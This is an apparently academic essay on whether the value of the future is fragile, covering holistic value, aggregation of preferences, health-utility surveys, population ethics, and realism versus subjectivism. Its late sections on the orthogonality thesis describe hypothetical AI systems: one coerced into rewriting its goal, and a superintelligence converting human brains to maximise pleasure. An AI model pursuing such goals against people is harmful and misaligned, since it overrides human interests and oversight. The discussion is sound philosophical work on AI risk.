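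On the object reading, an empty future may have no value. If people care about beauty only when somebody is there to enjoy it, unseen forests have no value by their standard. On the satisfaction reading, a future shaped by the third of Yudkowsky's imagined minds, the one that cares about everything except conscious experience, could be surprisingly good. If an unconscious agent can have preferences, a future that it arranges exactly as it likes satisfies all of them. A satisfaction theorist who wants to call that future worthless has to say that only the preferences of conscious beings count.

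### Two people with different fifth factors

Disagreement raises a similar problem even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose Ruth and Omar each value a future by multiplying its scores for knowledge, friendship, beauty, consciousness and one more factor, which is novelty for Ruth and loyalty to tradition for Omar. In Ruth's ideal future, everything she cares about scores 1 but loyalty to tradition scores 0.1, so this future is worth 1 to her and 0.1 to him. If value depends on both their preferences, counted equally, the future is worth the average, 0.55.

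| | Ruth | Omar | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's ideal future | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Omar's ideal future | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Compromise: novelty and tradition both at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ruth's ideal future, but with friendship at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.055 |

The 90% loss that Omar would suffer under Ruth's ideal becomes a 45% loss overall. Adding two holistic value functions reduces the loss, but only for the factors on which the two people differ. If *s* is the product of the four shared scores, *n* is novelty and *t* is tradition, equal weighting gives *s* × (*n* + *t*)/2. Novelty and tradition are now added together, while each shared factor still multiplies the total. When friendship, a shared factor, falls to 0.1, the overall value falls by 90%, as it does for Ruth and Omar separately.

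The softening also depends on there being just two people. Suppose a hundred people agree on the four factors but each has a different fifth, and a future that is ideal for one of them scores 0.1 for each of the other 99. The average is then 0.109. With *N* people, it is 0.1 + 0.9/*N*, which approaches 0.1 as *N* grows. Adding up preferences protects a future that most people like from a few people's very low scores, but it does not protect a future that suits only one person.

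In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to calculate a future's overall value by adding up its values for individuals. His theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the overall ranking, which is supposed to represent everyone, satisfies them too. It also assumes that two gambles are equally good overall if every person is indifferent between them. The gambles have fixed probabilities that everyone accepts. From these assumptions, Harsanyi proved that the overall value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant. If we also assume that a gamble is better overall whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, we can choose weights that are all positive.

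Multiplying Ruth's value by Omar's, for example, would violate these assumptions. Each person's ideal future is worth 1 to that person and 0.1 to the other, so a coin toss between the two futures is worth 0.55 to each. Both people are therefore indifferent between the toss and a certain future worth 0.55 to each of them. But multiplication would give each ideal future an overall value of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, making the toss worth 0.1 overall, while the certain future would be worth 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. The certain future would rank well above the toss even though neither person prefers it. Adding their values would rank the two options equally.

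Harsanyi's theorem requires us to add people's value functions, but each person's function need not be a sum of the values of a future's features. Ruth and Omar can therefore be thorough holists and still satisfy all his assumptions. The theorem also doesn't imply that their weights should be equal. Both their scales run from extinction at 0 to their own best future at 1, but this does not show that Omar's best future matters as much to him as Ruth's does to her. If he cared half as much and we weighted the two scales accordingly, Ruth's ideal would be worth (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.1)/3 = 0.7 and his would be worth 0.4.

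Some people would reject the conclusion because they care about equality. In the coin toss, one person is certain to end up with almost nothing, and in the future worth 0.55 to each, nobody does. Anyone who thinks this makes the certain future better has to deny that Ruth's and Omar's indifference settles which is better, or argue that their preferences leave out the inequality.

Rabinowicz gives a subjectivist another reason to resist. He does not think that combining different people's preferences has to mean weighing their strengths against each other. Someone torn between friendship and ambition may find that the two pull along different dimensions and may not be reconcilable, and the same could happen to an impartial person who takes on both Ruth's and Omar's preferences. The overall ranking would then be incomplete, contrary to one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Ruth's ideal would have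 values ranging from 0.1 to 1, and neither ideal would be better than the other.

### Fragility between humans

Ruth and Omar are a small example of a more general worry. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the argument for fragility should apply only to non-human minds. If extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values destroys nearly everything of worth, however small the difference, then each human's ideal future may be nearly worthless to other humans, which would make most people "paperclippers" relative to one another.

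Carlsmith's examples suggest that similar people can want very different outcomes in extreme cases. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They often think alike and belong to the same blogging communities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians might also disagree with each other about which pleasure was best. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a route through familiar territory and then branch off in opposite directions.

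The argument also applies to a single person over time. If reading a book or falling in love changes someone's values slightly, that person's future ideal may be nearly worthless by their present standard. At the extreme, people could trust only themselves, and only as they are at this moment. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks that a great many humans would produce something far better than paperclips. But he argues that anyone who accepts the general argument and still trusts other humans needs a further premise, such as that human values converge on reflection. He adds that people have never needed identical values to live together, partly because no one has had the power to rearrange everything.

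The argument is much stronger against the claim that almost any small error is fatal than against the sensitivity claim. If only some small errors are fatal, people may mostly differ in ways that do little harm. But present agreement is weak evidence that they do, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia*, gives two reasons. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with quite different ultimate values can all want them. People also have not yet reflected very much. Two walkers who start from the same spot will still be close together after 10 metres, whichever directions they choose, but perhaps not after 100 miles. If only a narrow range of futures is very good, the remaining disagreements would probably mean that each side's ideal future loses most of the value by the other's standards.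 Forethought still regards some mixture of partial agreement and compromise as the most likely route to a very good future, under the right conditions.

### Is one of them mistaken?

A realist holist would say that when Ruth and Omar disagree, at least one of them may be wrong, because the value of their ideal futures depends on which factors really matter.

| What really matters besides the four shared factors | Ruth's ideal | Omar's ideal |
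|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tradition | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both, as two further factors in the product | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

In the first two cases, one person's ideal is a disaster, and calling that person mistaken doesn't reduce the loss. If novelty and tradition both matter, each ideal is worth 0.1 and the compromise is worth only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A subjectivist who gives equal weight to Ruth and Omar would value the compromise at 0.6. So the disagreement can be worse under realism than a subjectivist would think. Under realism, it is harmless only if neither disputed factor matters.

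The realist also has to act without knowing which row is correct. Someone who thinks the first two rows are equally likely, and rules out the others, will give Ruth's ideal an expected value of 0.55, the same figure as before, with probabilities replacing the weights for people. The realist also faces the same difficulty about scales, because they must compare a loss on the theory that novelty matters with a loss on the theory that tradition matters.

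Realism does make it easier to explain why Ruth and Omar are disagreeing at all. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses an objection to his own account. If Bob's claim that abortion is wrong is true when Bob's own moral standard prohibits it, Sally can hardly dispute the claim, so they do not seem to disagree. Yudkowsky replies that Bob does not have direct access to everything his standard implies, so Sally can dispute what it prohibits. This explains how Bob could be mistaken and how Sally could correct him. But if Omar's standard includes tradition and Ruth's does not, each could be right about their own standard and still find the other's ideal future almost worthless.

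If there is a truth about value, people can also converge on it, though they may fail to find it, or find it and not care. Forethought distinguishes wanting to do some particular thing that happens to be good from wanting to do whatever is best. If Ruth only wants novelty, proof that tradition is what matters will not change what she wants. If she wants whatever is best, Omar's dissent is a reason to doubt her own view, provided he is about as likely to be right as she is. If Ruth is a subjectivist who goes by her own idealised preferences, his dissent is evidence only to the extent that the two of them would reflect in similar ways.

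## Whether people's preferences are holistic and settled enough

Ada's preferences are stipulated, but a subjectivist who thinks value depends on real people's preferences needs evidence that those preferences are holistic and definite enough to make value fragile. The most relevant studies are about how people value states of health, whole lives, populations and sets of dishes, so applying their results to the future of a galaxy takes some guesswork.

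### Losing one attribute of health, then another

The best numerical evidence comes from health economics. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3) describes a person's health by eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, ability to walk, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. Each attribute has five or six levels, so there are 972,000 possible combinations. In *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002), Feeny, Furlong and colleagues estimated values for all of them by surveying a random sample of people aged 16 or over in Hamilton, Ontario. A later study that used the index, *Physical activity as a mediator of the impact of chronic conditions*, gives the sample size as 504.

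Respondents rated health states on a thermometer-like scale. They also answered standard gamble questions, which measured the value of each state by the odds they would accept, just as Ada's choices measured the value of futures.

The resulting formula gives each level of each attribute a multiplier between 0 and 1. The value of a state is

*u* = 1.371 × (*b*₁ × *b*₂ × … × *b*₈) − 0.371,

where the *b*s are the eight multipliers, perfect health is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0. The lowest level of vision, which Statistics Canada's *Canadian Community Health Survey (CCHS)* words as "Unable to see at all", has a multiplier of 0.61. If someone is blind but otherwise in perfect health, the value is 1.371 × 0.61 − 0.371, or about 0.47, so blindness removes 53% of the value. The lowest level of hearing also has a multiplier of 0.61. If the same person becomes deaf as well, the value falls to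 0.14. The second loss removes another 33% of the original value, which is 70% of what was left.

Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, repeated the exercise in five Japanese cities. They fitted a formula to 774 people's answers and checked it against the answers of 263 others. The values below are calculated from the two formulas and assume that every attribute not mentioned is at its best level.

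| State of health | Hamilton | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Deaf | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Blind and deaf | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Blind and deaf, if the two losses simply added up | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Lowest level of cognition | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Lowest levels of cognition and emotion | −0.11 | 0.14 |

In Hamilton, hearing adds 0.53 to the value of a sighted person's health but only 0.33 to a blind person's. Each attribute is worth more when the others are intact, which is the kind of interaction a holist needs.

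The formula does not guarantee this result, because its general multiplicative form includes addition as a special case. Addition applies when the eight worst single losses sum to 1, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible state to 1 for perfect health. In Japan they sum to 4.50, and the Hamilton multipliers imply about 3.6. *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index* reports the same pattern for five attributes of life with urinary problems, with sums of 2.08 in one group of respondents and 3.16 in another. Losses that total several times the whole cannot all be separate contributions to it, as the first section argued about novelty and consciousness.

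Rejecting an additive formula does not establish a multiplicative one. In *Multi-Attribute Preference Functions*, Torrance, Furlong and colleagues distinguish additive, multiplicative and multilinear formulas, each of which suits a different kind of independence between attributes. A multilinear formula can have a separate coefficient for every group of attributes, which means up to 255 for eight attributes. One way to test the simpler multiplicative formula is to compare its predictions with values that other people give directly. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the Hamilton formula scored 0.88 for 73 health states, and the Japanese one scored 0.74 for 53.

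These are also averages, so they don't show whether any particular person multiplies. At least some respondents probably did not value health additively, because if they all had, the average would have been additive too. People might also answer differently if they lived with the conditions. Someone who hears only the word "blind" may think of little else, which would make each single loss look larger than it is and push the sum of the losses above 1.

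Even at face value, the losses are much smaller than the fragility thesis requires. Losing cognition, the most harmful single loss, leaves 20% of the value in Hamilton and 37% in Japan. A subjectivist can cite these surveys as good evidence that people's preferences about health are holistic, but not that losing one good thing leaves almost no value.

The percentages also depend on where zero is set. Blindness in Hamilton removes 53% of the value when measured from being dead, but 39% when measured from the worst possible state. People disagree about how these two points compare. In Japan, 226 of the 774 respondents considered the worst state no better than being dead, and the rest considered it better. *Incorporating Mortality in Health Utility Measures* (2020) reports that the Hamilton formula puts 78% of the 972,000 states below being dead, and that an equally available way of setting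 the scale would put 85% there. The Japanese formula puts almost none there. So the results of two surveys can both show that health is not additive and still differ widely on which states are better than being dead.

### Whole lives and whole populations

In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people to rate the desirability of entire lives. In three studies, people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one that continued for some mildly pleasant years. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it had some extra years that were only moderately bad. The researchers named the first effect after James Dean, the film star who died at 24, and the second after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps. Extra years mattered more at the end of a life than in the middle.

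The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes one of these experiments in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Participants read about a woman called Jen, who was extremely happy until she died instantly in a car accident. Whether she had lived for 30 years or 60 made no difference to their ratings. But the ratings fell when she had five extra years that were pleasant, though less happy than the rest.

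Adding up the value of each year cannot produce this pattern. If each of Jen's first 30 years is worth 10 and each of the next five is worth 6, the total rises from 300 to 330, but the average falls from 10 to about 9.4. People seem to have judged the life by something like its typical year, with extra weight on the ending.

This is holism, since the same five years would presumably improve a dull life. But this kind of holism doesn't support Yudkowsky's argument, because someone who ignores duration and judges a whole by its typical moment should rate endless replay very highly. Every moment is superb, and the ending is as good as the beginning. People may judge futures differently from lives, and may care about variety in both. Still, people could be holists without finding the replay nearly worthless.

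Populations raise a similar question, because one group can have more total happiness but less average happiness than another. Across nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021) found in *Population ethical intuitions* that people care about both. Unlike total happiness, average happiness is not additive over people, since a new life's effect on the average depends on how happy everyone else is.

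Because participants cared about the average, they preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world, as long as the newcomers suffered less than everybody else. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of −100, and another 1,000 arrive with −80 each. The average improves from −100 to −90, while the total worsens from −100,000 to −180,000. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for a better total, so reflection weakened at least some of the holism in their first answers.

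A commenter on *the psychology of population ethics*, a forum discussion of the results, considered ordinary people's views inconsistent as well as implausible, because people give suffering more weight than happiness and yet think it good to create neutral lives. But participants favoured creating neutral lives only slightly. In one experiment, 157 participants rated adding a neutral person at 4.23 on average, where 4 meant no change. Someone could also hold both judgements consistently by thinking that a person's existence has a little value beyond their happiness. Still, the two judgements make it hard to find a simple rule behind the answers.

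### A larger set of dishes at a lower price

Christopher Hsee's *Less Is Better* (1998) gives a clearer case of a preference that people would probably abandon. One set of dinnerware had 24 pieces, all in good condition. A larger set had the same 24 pieces, seven more good ones and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered about $30 for the smaller and $32 for the larger.

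The effect also appears in real purchases. The economist John List (2002) held auctions at a sports-card show, where people bid more for ten cards in good condition than for the same ten with three inferior cards added. The effect disappeared when people could see both bundles. Andrew Vonasch and colleagues (2023) described their close replication of Hsee's studies as mostly successful.

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot, but everyone can see that a broken plate is bad. A buyer who sees both sets also realises that the larger one contains everything in the smaller, and that they can throw the broken pieces away. It would be very odd for a buyer who has noticed this to keep insisting on a lower price for the larger set.

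Jen's extra years may not be like the broken plates. No one can throw away the last five years of a life, and a person might sincerely think that a life should not tail off. Kahneman reports that, to his surprise, the extra years still made her life seem worse when the same participants judged both versions one right after the other. So a comparison can remove one holistic judgement and leave another in place, and we can't tell which will survive without making the comparison.

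The effect seen with the dishes may also distort judgments about Yudkowsky's three minds. Repetition is an obvious defect, while the amount of joy in a galaxy is almost impossible to judge by itself. A reader who considers the replay alone may therefore condemn it more harshly than one who compares it with extinction, a galaxy of mild contentment and a 5% chance of the best future. But Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that comparing options side by side can also mislead people, by making them overestimate how much a difference will matter to them once they are living with just one of the options.

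### When there is no preference to find

All of this assumes that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave reason to doubt this in an experiment published in 1971. Participants saw pairs of bets with similar expected winnings and chose one bet from each pair. One bet offered a high chance of a small prize, and the other a lower chance of a larger prize. Later, they put a price on each bet. Of the 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in *every* pair where they had chosen the safer one.

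Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, but in 1979 they reported that they had been unable to explain it away. A natural explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they set a price and on the chance of winning when they choose. In *The Construction of Preference* (2006), Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people often have no ready-made preference to report, so they construct one when asked, partly from cues in the question.

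This is awkward for anyone who uses gambles to measure the value of futures. Suppose someone chooses endless replay for certain over a 30% chance of the best future. We then ask for the lowest chance they would accept instead of the replay, and they say 5%. The replay is worth at least 0.3 according to the first answer, but only 0.05 according to the second. If there is no fact about which answer expresses the person's real preference, there is no fact about whether the replay is nearly worthless to them.

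Preferences over whole futures seem especially likely to be unsettled. People choose between jobs, houses and holidays often enough to learn what they like, but they have no experience of choosing between whole futures and seeing the results.

Some futures can still be judged clearly when a person's preferences are unsettled. Suppose a person switches between averaging five scores and multiplying them, depending on how the question is worded.

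| Future | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All five factors at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Novelty at 0.1, the rest at 1 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| All five factors at 0 | 0 | 0 |

A universe of paperclips is worthless on either method. The methods give different results for the future without much novelty, which is the kind of future the sensitivity claim is about. For this person, that future is neither definitely good nor definitely close to worthless. Subjectivism would then support the modest claim that losing everything is terrible, but not the claim that losing one thing is nearly as bad.

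The target also gets wider in one respect, because the more methods a person wavers between, the more futures there will be that no other future definitely beats. Suppose a second future has full novelty but scores only 0.7 on each of the other four factors. Its average is 0.76 and its product is 0.24, so averaging favours the first future and multiplying favours the second. If the person has no settled method, neither future is better than the other.

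### What people would prefer on reflection

An idealising subjectivist has a good reply, which is that value depends on what people would want on reflection rather than on their first answer to a questionnaire. On reflection, the dinnerware buyers would raise their price for the larger set. The gamblers could notice that their prices contradict their choices and decide which to revise. On this view, instability in people's ordinary answers is a reason to distrust those answers, but not to conclude that people have no underlying preferences.

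The reply works well when everyone can see what the mistake was, but less well when reflection could reasonably end in more than one place. Imagine somebody who first thinks hard about the superb experience, decides that more of it can only be good, and then learns to regard boredom as a quirk of evolution. If the same person had started by thinking about a life spent making discoveries, they might have come to regard the replay as a kind of death. Neither line of thought has to contain an error. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Carlsmith similarly argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, that they may give different results, and that it is hard to say what would make one of them right.

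The subjectivist can respond by counting only what every reasonable route agrees on, as with Ada's incomplete preferences. If the replay's value ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, the loss of novelty would be severe on every route, but a range of 0.05 to 0.7 would leave open whether it was severe. The evidence so far doesn't favour the narrow range. Reflection moved Caviola's participants towards total happiness, which is additive, but they were considering how to combine different people's happiness, not how to combine novelty with consciousness. The health surveys suggest that some interactions are strong and similar in two countries, but they measured careful answers to an interviewer rather than the results of long reflection.

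Alternatively, the subjectivist could choose one procedure for reflection and declare its results authoritative. This would settle the value of the replay, but somebody who chose a different procedure could get a different answer.

### The realist's evidence

Realists usually support claims about organic unities by asking how good various wholes seem, and people's answers vary with how they are asked. This is a problem for realists even though, on their view, the value of the replay does not depend on whether anyone can make up their mind about it. Moore's isolation test, in which we judge a thing on its own, is a good example, because Hsee's participants gave their least defensible answers when they saw one set alone. Comparing two things, as Moore did with his beautiful and ugly worlds, should help, but a realist who relies on a single striking case makes no such comparison.

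For the realist, however, this is a problem of evidence. If intuitions about the future without much novelty waver between 0.82 and 0.1, the realist can hold that one of these figures, or some third, is correct and that we do not yet know which. They can then weigh the figures by probability, as in the dispute between Ruth and Omar. A subjectivist whose standard is a wavering preference has no unknown correct figure to be uncertain about, because learning more about the preference would show only that it wavers. An idealising subjectivist can face both problems, since they may not know what people would want on reflection, and there may be no single thing people would want.

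Suppose people stopped wavering and, after comparing the replay with every alternative in every order, all preferred even a 2% chance of the best future to the replay. That would settle the matter for a subjectivist who takes those people's considered preferences as the standard, even if people dislike repetition only because boredom helped their ancestors find food. A realist would still have to ask whether a dislike with that origin is a reliable guide to what is good, and surveying more preferences could not answer that.

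## What divides realists and subjectivists once holism is set aside

A view on which the value of a future is the sum of the values of its parts can be just as hard to satisfy as a holistic one. So doubting that organic unities exist, or that people have settled preferences about whole futures, is not enough to show that value is robust.

### A narrow target without holism

The resources a civilisation could ever reach can be divided into equal parcels, such as star systems. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a linear view, each parcel contributes to the value of the future independently of the others, so twice as many parcels used equally well are worth twice as much. Total utilitarianism is a familiar example.

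To do well on such a view, a civilisation has to be enormous. By their figures, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. The civilisation also has to use its resources well. Some arrangement of a parcel of resources yields the most value, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The loss from repeating a different one depends on how much worse the alternatives are.

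Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most alternatives to be far worse. They think value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, like wealth and city size, with a few cases many times larger than the typical one. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic episodes, though they suspect he was exaggerating. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, but this is weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that even someone unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail should expect one, because averaging over the possibilities produces it.

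Suppose the best use of a parcel is worth 1, and a civilisation settles on a use that is better than 99% of the alternatives but worth only 0.02. If it uses every parcel this way, the future is worth 2% as much as the best possible one. To reach half the value of the best possible future, it would have to put about 49% of the parcels to the best use instead.

The two futures differ only in the kind of thing that fills the parcels, so the sensitivity claim holds here without any holism. A hedonist who cares only about how intense pleasures are could accept it. But it doesn't reproduce Yudkowsky's verdicts on the three minds. Several different losses can be fatal only if the goods interact *within* a parcel. A linear view allows this because it requires independence only between parcels.

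### Views with an upper limit

Many people find it hard to accept what linear views imply about a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, all within our solar system. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of this utopia. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, the gamble is worth 200,000 times as much as even an ideal Milky Way.

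Someone can avoid this by holding that value has an upper bound, so that extra resources eventually add almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are hard to satisfy too. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, there are probably so many other civilisations that humanity makes only a tiny difference to the total. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so value is still roughly linear in what humanity does.

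The bound could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Suppose that *x* star systems of good lives are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), so that one is worth 0.5 and no number of them is worth more than 1. A civilisation then fills every star system it can reach with good lives, except one, which contains equally weighty suffering. If we apply the curve to the goods and the bads separately and then subtract, the goods score almost 1 and the bads 0.5, so the future is worth just under 0.5, although nearly everything in it is good. A second star system of suffering would reduce this to about 0.33.

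If we subtract the bads from the goods *before* applying the curve, the suffering hardly matters and the future is worth almost 1. This view is easy to satisfy, provided the bound is low enough for humanity to approach. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible because a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of bads would cancel out, so adding one star system of utopia would raise the future from the level of extinction to halfway towards the best possible.

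This easygoing view is not additive. On the numbers above, one star system of utopia is worth 0.5 and two are worth 0.67 rather than 1. The pair is therefore an organic unity by Moore's definition, and in this case holism makes value *less* fragile.

These calculations don't depend on the source of value, but realists and subjectivists would choose between the views differently. A subjectivist has to ask whether the relevant people's preferences level off as resources grow. Forethought expects self-interested wants to level off quickly and altruistic ones more slowly, if at all. Exceptions are possible, since someone could want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. A subjectivist who counts mostly ordinary wants therefore has some reason to accept a low bound.

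A realist has to ask which view is true, and may be unsure. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their confidence equally between a linear view, which values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, and two bounded views, which each value it at 0.8. The average is just over a half, so the utopia seems mostly great, but this assumes that the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone averaging this way would have had to cut the linear view's weight by a similar factor when they heard, which seems absurd. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give the linear view more influence, which makes the combined standard harder to meet.

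### Simple values and complex ones

In a comment under *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Toby Ord linked complex value with anti-realism and simple value with realism. If value is fundamental, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses (Occam's razor) counts against a long list of basic goods. Ord objected to how confidently other people on the site dismissed realism. He cited a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism. Someone pointed out in reply that specialists in metaethics were much more evenly divided, at 42.5% to 38.2%.

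How complex a value function is doesn't determine how fragile it is. So even if Ord's pairing is right, a realist can't rule out fragility on the grounds that value is simple. If value is the sum of a thousand equally important goods, losing one removes a thousandth of the total. The product of five scores is a much simpler rule, but one very low score removes almost all the value.

Complexity matters more for misspecification. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of copying each good correctly, independently of the others, and creates a future that contains only the goods it copied. With a thousand equal goods that add up, the future has on average 99% of the value it could have had. If the goods multiply, a single omission brings the value to zero, and the chance of copying all thousand is about 1 in 23,000. With only five goods, the chance of copying them all would be 95%. So a simple multiplicative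 rule would be fragile but fairly easy to copy, as long as the goods were easy to define, which novelty and friendship probably aren't.

In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao offers realists a probabilistic reason to expect simplicity. Suppose people judge that ten kinds of act are wrong, such as injuring others and breaking promises. If each is wrong for its own separate reason, the moral facts could have turned out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, only one of which matches the judgements. Now suppose a single feature makes acts wrong, such as causing suffering, and only one of 20 candidate features matches the judgements. If we treat the possibilities within each hypothesis as equally likely, the single-feature hypothesis makes the judgements about 50 times as probable (1/20 against 1/1,024). Unless we were already far more confident in separate duties, we should prefer the simpler theory. We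 might prefer it even if it contradicted a few of our judgements, since some of them could be mistaken.

This reasoning can support a fragile value function. Someone who thinks losing novelty, contact with reality or consciousness would be disastrous could explain all three verdicts by the principle that these goods are worth little apart from one another.

It won't persuade every realist. Zhao observes that naturalists, who think ethics describes part of the natural world, tend to expect simple explanations. Non-naturalists have less reason to, because they think morality is separate from nature. Moore was a non-naturalist, and so was Ross, who wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". The leading early defenders of organic unities therefore had less reason than naturalists to expect value to be simple.

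Zhao argues that anti-realists may have no good reason to sacrifice their existing judgements for a simpler theory. A simpler theory may not be easier to use, since people make most everyday moral judgements without effort, while working out what utilitarianism requires can take a forbidding amount of calculation. However, Zhao uses "anti-realist" for someone who denies that there are moral truths in any robust sense. A subjectivist who thinks people's preferences make some things truly good counts as a realist in Zhao's sense, and can use the argument from probability too. But such a subjectivist has little reason to expect simplicity in the first place, since evolution and culture need not have produced tidy preferences. Ord's pairing therefore has some merit, but it reflects a difference in starting expectations that evidence could overturn.

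### Finding out what is good, and caring about it

Realism may matter more for how agents behave. If goodness doesn't depend on attitudes, a capable agent might discover it, as it might discover a theorem, and then pursue it. Such an agent would correct its values even if it started with a flawed copy of human ones. The sensitivity claim could still be true, because the nearly worthless futures would be just as bad, but the agent would avoid them.

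The usual reason for doubting this is the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that agents at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a strong version, on which nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, on which this need only be true in some environment.

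An agent's environment can give it reasons to change its goal that have nothing to do with discovering what is good. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine that wants only to maximise paperclips. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximiser rewrites its goal because this leads to more paperclips. Without such pressure, it would normally keep its goal, since it would judge any replacement by how many paperclips would result.

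Müller and Cannon think that a superintelligent machine would reason beyond its goal, because by definition it would surpass humans in virtually every domain, including ethics. If a machine built to win at Go can work out that it can't win once someone has switched it off, they see no reason why it couldn't also work out that killing everyone is bad. Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim doesn't mean being able to conclude that it is true. More intelligence makes it harder, for example, to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it may be false that killing everyone is bad. If it means "violates the Ten Commandments", the machine can recognize that the claim is true without being motivated by it.

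Realism might give "bad" a meaning that the machine would care about, but realism alone is not enough. Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order" requires that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that any such agent who learns it will act on it. Even if each condition had a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only 12.5%. He doubts that all three hold but does not rule it out, so he thinks this possibility lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it.

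A realist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis by denying that every intelligent agent could learn the moral truth, or that learning it would be enough to motivate them. Bostrom thinks the thesis may be true even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them. In a passage quoted in *The domain of orthogonality*, he points out that an agent could be superb at achieving its goals but lack some faculty that full understanding requires.

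A realist who rejects the thesis has to argue for a closer link between truth and motivation. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) calls this the "motivating belief objection". If some true beliefs necessarily motivate, and more intelligent agents have more true beliefs, then a superintelligence must have certain goals. The argument is strongest if such an agent would discover moral facts. But intelligence need not bring every kind of true belief, and the realist's opponents dispute that moral beliefs necessarily motivate.

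Subjectivists can reject the orthogonality thesis too, because a theory of what makes things good does not settle which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects it on the grounds that knowledge and values evolved together in living organisms and both serve survival and growth, and a subjectivist could accept that argument. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we think of an agent's changing goal as a path through a space of possible goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that the path could end almost anywhere, and the Tall Order implies that it has only one possible end. On an intermediate view, it has several possible ends, and a designer would have to start the agent near a good one.

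Even an agent that acted on the moral truth might not bring about a future that people wanted. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn all the matter it could, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. The result would be close to the best possible future by the realist's standard, but might be nearly worthless by the standard of our present preferences.

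If value is fragile, the agent also has to discover the truth in detail. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) cites Klincewicz and Frank's warning that, without a reliable way to find moral truths, an AI built on realist assumptions may mistake bias for moral fact. Suppose value is the product of five factors and such an agent correctly identifies only four. If it maximises those four without restraint, it could drive the fifth close to zero while believing that it is acting for the best.

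### Whether people would converge

People are also capable agents and could go wrong in the same ways. In an essay, Forethought asks whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. Introducing the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Will MacAskill says he was surprised by how many people hope for something like this, including some with quite anti-realist views.

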